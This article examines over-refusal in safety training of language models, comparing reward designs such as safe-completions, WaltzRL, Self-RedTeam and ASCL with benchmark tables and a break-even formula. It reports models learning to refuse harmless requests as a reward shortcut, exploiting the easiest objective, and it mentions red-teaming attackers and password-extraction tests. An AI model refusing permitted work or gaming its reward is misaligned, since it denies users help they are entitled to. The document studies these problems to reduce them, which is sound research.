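SEAR did best, even against a TARS model more than four times its size. But the combined score is a poor guide to over-refusal on its own, because it favors uneven results. A model that blocked every attack by refusing everything would score 0.71, slightly more than a model with 70 percent on both safety and compliance. A score of 0.930 could mean 93 percent on both, or perfect safety with only 85 percent compliance.

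The summed rewards also scored higher than the answer reward alone, even though they made the model worse on harmless prompts during training. Rewarding harmful reasoning may therefore have helped even when training was unstable, and using separate rewards raised the score by about as much again. Each version produced only one averaged model, so it's hard to know how much of either gain is noise.

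### IH-Challenge: overrefusal as a shortcut

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran into the same problem with a different kind of training in *IH-Challenge*. Their dataset teaches a model which instructions to follow when they conflict. The system message, which sets the rules, has the highest priority, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools. For example, if the system message says to keep a PIN secret, the model should not reveal it when the user asks.

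During training, another language model writes the conflicting message, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it. A short Python program then checks whether the response followed the higher-priority instruction. The experiment usefully complements those with learned judges, because a program that looks for a PIN doesn't give higher scores for apologetic wording. A refusal still passes because it doesn't contain the PIN.

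The researchers expected the model to learn shortcuts such as refusing whenever it sees a password. They therefore added an Anti-Overrefusal set of harmless requests that look forbidden, where refusing counts as a failure. In one example, the system message includes a password and labels it as not confidential.

Two sets of tasks measured over-refusal in GPT-5-Mini after it was trained on the full dataset. Each task appears to involve a conflict but doesn't, and a higher score means less over-refusal.

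| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IH-Challenge over-refusal | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| TensorTrust over-refusal | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The first test closely resembles the Anti-Overrefusal training tasks, so the perfect score is limited evidence that the training generalizes. TensorTrust, which draws on an online game about extracting passwords, is a better test of generalization. The score there barely changed. The training kept over-refusal from getting worse but did not reduce it.

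Guo and colleagues also trained models on parts of the dataset, which shows what the extra tasks contributed. The single-constraint tasks have one rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding swear words. The multi-constraint tasks combine two to six rules, and the input-conditioned tasks require the model to find something in a message and report it in a strict format.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal score | Safety | Helpfulness |
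|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without Anti-Overrefusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Multi-constraint and input-conditioned only | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Without the Anti-Overrefusal tasks, the model became slightly more robust and safer but refused more. The over-refusal score for the full dataset equals the average of the two tests in the previous table. The untrained model averages 0.85 on those tests, so leaving out the tasks put over-refusal performance only slightly below the untrained model's. The drop in helpfulness from 0.773 to 0.613 is stronger evidence that refusals spread, because it comes from safety-sensitive conversations that don't resemble the training tasks.

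More surprisingly, removing the single-constraint tasks as well (last row) restored most of the helpfulness, even though the training data still had no examples that penalized needless refusal. A likely reason is that refusing satisfies many single rules but fails when the model must also produce valid JSON and include a particular word. Tasks that a refusal can't solve may protect against over-refusal almost as well as harmless prompts do.

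### Is the training method to blame?

In 2023, users often blamed over-refusal on "too much RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Llama 2's chat model became a standing joke when it declined to help someone kill a Linux process because it wouldn't harm "any other living being". (It then suggested several tools for managing processes, one of them called "kill".)

Lambert says it is inaccurate to blame the training method for such failures. In his view, the method and the developers' data collection guidelines together produced the balance the developers wanted between safety and other abilities. Deployment settings such as the system prompt also contributed, and some services add separate filters that block requests before the model sees them. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert adds that the refusals reflected an overly cautious period of development rather than the algorithm's potential.

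His account implies that the same algorithm should produce very different amounts of refusal when developers change the data. *How RLHF works, part 2*, an older Interconnects post, describes how developers can make that change. The preference data marks refusal as the better response to a harmful request but can mark it as the worse response to a borderline one.

Several experiments bear him out. In each row of the table, the algorithm stayed the same.

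| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen team, non-thinking mode | Reward | 96.6% refusals with the guard-only reward, 5.3% with the hybrid |
| Kim and colleagues | Harmless prompts and their reward added | Refusals no longer took over |
| Kim and colleagues | Reward on harmful prompts | Similar trade-off to adding harmless prompts |
| Guo and colleagues | Anti-Overrefusal tasks removed | Helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613 |

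These results show that reinforcement learning on safety doesn't inevitably produce mass refusal. The algorithm may still matter, but testing that would require holding the data fixed and changing the algorithm instead.

Kim and colleagues ran a version of that test, training models on the same prompts by imitation and with a form of DPO, and varying the share of harmful prompts as before. The share made little difference to these models, but it moved the models trained with reinforcement learning along the whole range from compliant to safe. Reinforcement learning therefore makes an unbalanced set of prompts more dangerous, although it also gave better results with a well-balanced one. The comparison with imitation is imperfect because the imitation model learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, not from a reward.

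*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified algorithm that reacts more strongly to a low-scoring response in a group that otherwise does well. The paper uses each to train Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones from OR-Bench, with a reward near zero for over-refusal. Rewards on harmful prompts were almost the same, but the modified algorithm earned higher rewards on harmless prompts. Since the data and reward function were the same, the choice of algorithm made a difference, at least on the prompts used in training.

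Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause more over-refusal than supervised training. *CHASE* found harmless examples unnecessary during GRPO but critical during the supervised stage that followed. However, that GRPO run stalled well short of full refusal, so it may have had less need for harmless examples because it taught less refusal.

Discussing a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, Lambert says his intuition is that reinforcement learning "will always optimize the easiest objective to move". In safety training, refusing harmful prompts is often the easiest way to raise the reward. The data and the reward determine whether refusals score well, and the algorithm affects how thoroughly the policy exploits this. Lambert is right that developers can prevent over-refusal without giving up reinforcement learning, but because the method amplifies small flaws in the data, it is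 partly responsible when those flaws lead to refusals.

None of this settles what happened to Llama 2, because the experiments used later models, most of them small, and no one has retrained the 2023 chat models with the same algorithm and different data. The closest evidence from that period comes from Bai and colleagues, who attributed the stock replies of Anthropic's early models to both the training and the data.

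## Rewards that rank a safe answer above a refusal

A policy drifts toward refusal when refusals earn more reward on average than the answers it would otherwise give. Preventing this requires rewarding a safe answer more than a refusal, by enough to offset the risk that the judge rates the answer unsafe.

### When answering pays

Let a safe answer earn a, a refusal f and an unsafe answer u, and let q be the probability that the judge rates an answer unsafe. Answering pays when its average reward is higher than that of a refusal:

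(1 − q)a + qu > f

Solved for q, the condition is

q < (a − f) / (a − u)

If a = 1, f = 0.5 and u = 0, answering earns a higher average reward than refusing as long as the judge rates fewer than half of the answers unsafe. If the developer lowers u to −2, the limit falls to 0.5/3, or one in six. A harsher penalty deters harmful answers, but it also makes refusing the better choice on more prompts. Under a pass/fail safety reward, a and f are both 1, so the limit is zero. With the Qwen team's hybrid reward, answering with a helpfulness rating of 1 earns more on average than refusing until q reaches about 55 percent.

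False alarms raise q as much as real harm does. If the judge rates 10 percent of answers unsafe (q = 0.1), answering earns more than refusing on average as long as f is below 0.9 when u = 0, or below 0.7 when u = −2.

Grading violations by severity makes a strict penalty less likely to push the policy toward refusal. Suppose 10 percent of answers contain a minor violation, 1 percent contain a serious one, and the rest are safe and earn 1. If every violation earns −2, answering earns 0.67 on average. If serious violations earn −2 and minor ones earn 0, the average rises to 0.87. If a refusal earns 0.7, answering earns more than refusing only under the graded penalty.

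The limit applies to the policy's current answers, even if it could learn to give safer ones. The earlier policy refuses 20 percent of the time, answers safely 50 percent and answers harmfully 30 percent. The failure rate of its answers, q, is therefore 37.5 percent, above the limit of one in six for u = −2. The average reward is 0, so before normalization the advantages are +0.5 for refusals, +1 for safe answers and −2 for harmful ones. These advantages make refusals more common, but they also push the policy away from harmful answers and toward safe ones. If the policy learns which answers fail before it comes to refuse almost every time, q drops, and refusals become less common once q is below one in six.

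A policy can also lower q by giving vaguer answers. If every safe answer earns the same reward, a vague one earns as much as a useful one and is less likely to fail. Training could then replace refusals with answers that are hardly more useful.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI's method for GPT-5 avoids a fixed reward for refusals by scoring how helpful each one is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it depend too much on a request's wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained with refusals, how to wire a circuit that ignites a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

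The new training has two stages. In supervised training, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline, minor violations. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked, but it can also be high if the response explains a refusal well and offers relevant alternatives.

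A bare refusal is perfectly safe but earns very little reward. This table uses invented scores to show how the product ranks four responses to a dual-use request, one whose answer has both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guidance | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Full instructions, rated a severe violation | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

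The ranking is sensible, but the reward can't fall below 0, so it does little to discourage risky answers. If the safety model wrongly passed the full instructions two times out of three, they would earn 0.6 on average, slightly more than the general guidance. They would earn more than a bare refusal even if they passed only one time in ten. The method therefore needs a safety model that rarely misses serious violations.

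Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled o4-mini and differed only in safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Each model gave four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model judged whether each response was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The table compares the models trained with safe-completions with those trained with refusals.

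| Prompts | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, production pair | Helpfulness, production pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Higher |

The helpfulness scale gives a hard refusal 1, a response that only explains the risks 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives 3, so the average can rise by a point if the model writes better refusals. The large gain on malicious prompts therefore doesn't mean that the model started answering them. On benign prompts, where over-refusal would show up, the controlled pair differed only slightly, and the ratings don't measure how often either model refused.

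Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses safe and 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent.

When the new models failed, they usually did less harm. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues say these additional failures were probably less severe. A reward that favors partial answers can be expected to cause some extra failures of this kind.

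The comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the supervised examples also changed. OpenAI had also relaxed its policy on illicit behavior to allow broad overviews of subjects such as common car theft methods. If the safety model follows a policy like that, fewer answers count as unsafe, so q falls and answering earns more reward than refusing in more cases.

### Rewards that depend on the prompt

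Other methods give refusals one fixed reward on harmful prompts and another on harmless ones. WaltzRL, the method in *The Alignment Waltz*, gives a response a reward of 1 if it is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which the reward for a response is the sum of two scores. The first is H if the response is harmless and −H if it is harmful. The second is R if the response refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and −R otherwise.

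A third method is Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL), from *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On harmful prompts, a safe response earns a reward of 1.5. On "sensitive" prompts, which look harmful but aren't, a safe response earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0.

The last column of the table applies the break-even formula to each reward, leaving out penalties for faulty formatting.

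| Method | Prompt | Safe answer | Refusal | Unsafe answer | Answering pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaltzRL | Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | q is below 1 |
| WaltzRL | Harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Self-RedTeam | Harmless | H + R | H − R | R − H | q is below R/H |
| Self-RedTeam | Harmful | H − R | H + R | −H − R | Never |
| ASCL | Sensitive | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Always |
| ASCL | Harmful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Never |

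All three methods reward safe answers more than refusals on harmless prompts, but none does so on harmful prompts. SEAR and the Jev study, whose helpfulness term covers only harmless prompts, also don't reward safe answers to harmful prompts more than refusals. A policy could earn the maximum reward under any of the three methods by refusing every harmful request and answering all the others. These methods address over-refusal but don't teach a model to find the safe part of a harmful request.

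Mislabeled prompts can reverse the intended ranking. In Self-RedTeam, a guard classifier labels each prompt. If it labels a harmless prompt harmful, a refusal earns 2R more than a safe answer.

ASCL has a different weakness. As Wang and colleagues describe its reward, an unsafe answer that complies with a sensitive prompt still gets 1.0, twice as much as a refusal. If a harmful request ended up among the sensitive prompts, training would favor a dangerous answer over a refusal. Withholding the compliance reward from unsafe answers would lower the break-even limit to two-thirds.

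### Training with a critic

WaltzRL trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together. One answers the user, and the other decides whether the answer is unsafe or an over-refusal. If it is either, the second model writes feedback and the first revises its answer. The second model's reward for this feedback is the revised answer's reward minus the original answer's. Turning an over-refusal into a safe answer therefore earns +1, turning a good answer into a bad one earns −1, and no change in reward earns 0. The second model receives this reward only if it also labeled the original answer correctly.

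The table compares WaltzRL with simpler methods. Attack success is an average over three benchmarks of harmful prompts. The over-refusal columns cover OR-Bench-Hard and the harmless prompts in FORTRESS, another safety benchmark.

| Method | Attack success | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Original model with untrained critic | 13.4% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
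| Original model told its error | 7.0% | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| One model trained with the same reward | 12.2% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

Training a single model with WaltzRL's reward but no critic produced most of the drop in over-refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, WaltzRL's refusal rate was only two points lower than that model's. The critic mainly improved safety, cutting attack success from 12.2 to 3.7 percent.

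In the third row, a standard sentence based on the correct labels told the model that its response was unsafe or an over-refusal. This worked well for unsafe responses but less well for refusals. The researchers suggest that a model needs an explanation before it will write something that looks risky.

In one ablation, the researchers trained only the critic. Average over-refusal on the two benchmarks was 14.2 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for the full method, and attack success was 5.1 percent. In another, they rewarded feedback for the quality of the revised answer instead of how much the answer improved. Attack success rose to 8.4 percent, but over-refusal fell slightly, to 6.7 percent. Rewarding improvement therefore mainly helped safety.

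The borderline training prompts came from the larger OR-Bench collection, which may explain why over-refusal fell so much on OR-Bench-Hard but hardly at all on FORTRESS. The original model also refused few FORTRESS prompts, so it had less room to improve there.

WaltzRL's reward doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so a vague answer to a harmless prompt earns as much as a thorough one. After training, the critic correctly labeled only 60.6 percent of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. But it intervened on only 6.7 percent of AlpacaEval's general instructions, so its mistakes could do little harm in ordinary use.

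### Training against an attacker

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker earns reward when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless prompt. It can therefore find over-refusals that a fixed set of prompts would miss. Half of the 26,000 training prompts were harmless. The full method also trains the model to imitate examples of ordinary helpful answers.

The table shows the share of harmless prompts that five models answered before and after training.

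| Model | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.2% to 89.0% | 99.2% to 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% to 96.0% | 99.2% to 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6% to 96.3% | 99.2% to 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.4% to 94.9% | 98.4% to 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with safety training removed | 98.8% to 92.0% | 99.2% to 80.6% |

The four models that started with their safety training intact refused fewer XSTest prompts afterward, but all five models refused somewhat more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, apparently because those prompts use the same tactics as the disguised attacks the models had learned to resist. The gain in safety was much larger than this increase in refusals. For the standard Llama model, WildJailbreak's harmful prompts succeeded 67.5 percent of the time before training and 21.4 percent after.

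A penalty for refusing harmless prompts doesn't always prevent over-refusal. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports an ablation that removed both the examples of helpful answers and the hidden reasoning that the model normally writes before it responds. Llama then answered only 52.8 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 93.6 percent under the full method. The paper credits the hidden reasoning for the difference, but the helpful examples may also have contributed.

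Another ablation shows that counting refusals isn't enough to detect a loss of quality. Qwen2.5-14B, trained with hidden reasoning but without the helpful examples, answered 97.1 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, more than the original model did, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. Adding the examples raised the win rate to 38.1 percent. A version trained with neither the reasoning nor the examples scored 37.7 percent, so the reward can't be the only cause of the drop.

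### Paying separately for compliance

ASCL lets a reasoning model look up safety rules when they seem relevant. The model first learned to do this by imitating about 3,400 examples. It then went through reinforcement learning on 923 harmful prompts and 2,500 sensitive ones, without a KL penalty. Qwen3Guard scored both safety and compliance.

Wang and colleagues report over-refusal on five benchmarks. The table lists OR-Bench-Hard separately from the simple average of the other four because the sensitive prompts in training came from OR-Bench.

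| Model and stage | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 65.7% | 19.8% | 2.6% |
| After imitation | 96.0% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.9% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| After imitation | 97.2% | 43.8% | 7.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
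| Qwen3-14B, original | 73.8% | 15.6% | 3.5% |
| After imitation | 97.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98.6% | 7.3% | 5.5% |

Imitation made the models much safer but sharply increased over-refusal. Reinforcement learning then reduced over-refusal on every benchmark and made the models slightly safer still. The reward also helped on prompts unlike those used in training.

Compared with the original models, though, over-refusal fell only on OR-Bench-Hard. On the other four benchmarks, it rose to about 1.6 to 2.3 times its level before training. These increases don't show in the average over all five, which barely changed for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 6.04 to 6.00 percent. The safety results also deserve some caution, because Qwen3Guard supplied both the training reward and the test scores.

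The final models were trained with a modified version of GRPO that gives more weight to whichever choice is rarer in a group, looking up the rules or not. This change doesn't explain the drop in over-refusal, because the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 4.4 percent over-refusal with ordinary GRPO and 6.0 percent with the modified version. The modified version did better on general reasoning tasks.

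A small difference in reward can decide a policy's behavior. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to discourage unnecessary lookups by subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever the model looked up the rules on a sensitive prompt. In fewer than 50 steps, the model stopped looking them up on those prompts altogether. A safe answer still earned 1.5, but when all eight answers to a prompt are safe and compliant, the 0.1 penalty may be the only difference in reward left for GRPO to magnify.

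### Over-refusal in deployed models

Developers report very low over-refusal rates for some deployed models, but they use their own test prompts. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.05 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4. The margins of error were 0.09 and 0.07 points, so the difference may be noise. Opus 4.1 also responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of harmful requests, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4. The over-refusal rates aren't comparable with those on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts were chosen because several models refused them.

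In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Cybersecurity is a hard case because defenders and attackers often need the same information.

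OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at completing unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. Completing unsafe requests safely is the aim of safe-completions, which suggests that OpenAI still trains for it. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI wants its models to refuse these requests, so the increase doesn't show whether Astra refuses too many harmless security questions.

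All of these figures come from the companies that built the models. Successive models differ in much more than their safety rewards, so the figures can't show which reward worked best. OpenAI also runs separate safety classifiers alongside Astra, so the model's own refusal rate doesn't cover everything a user may encounter.
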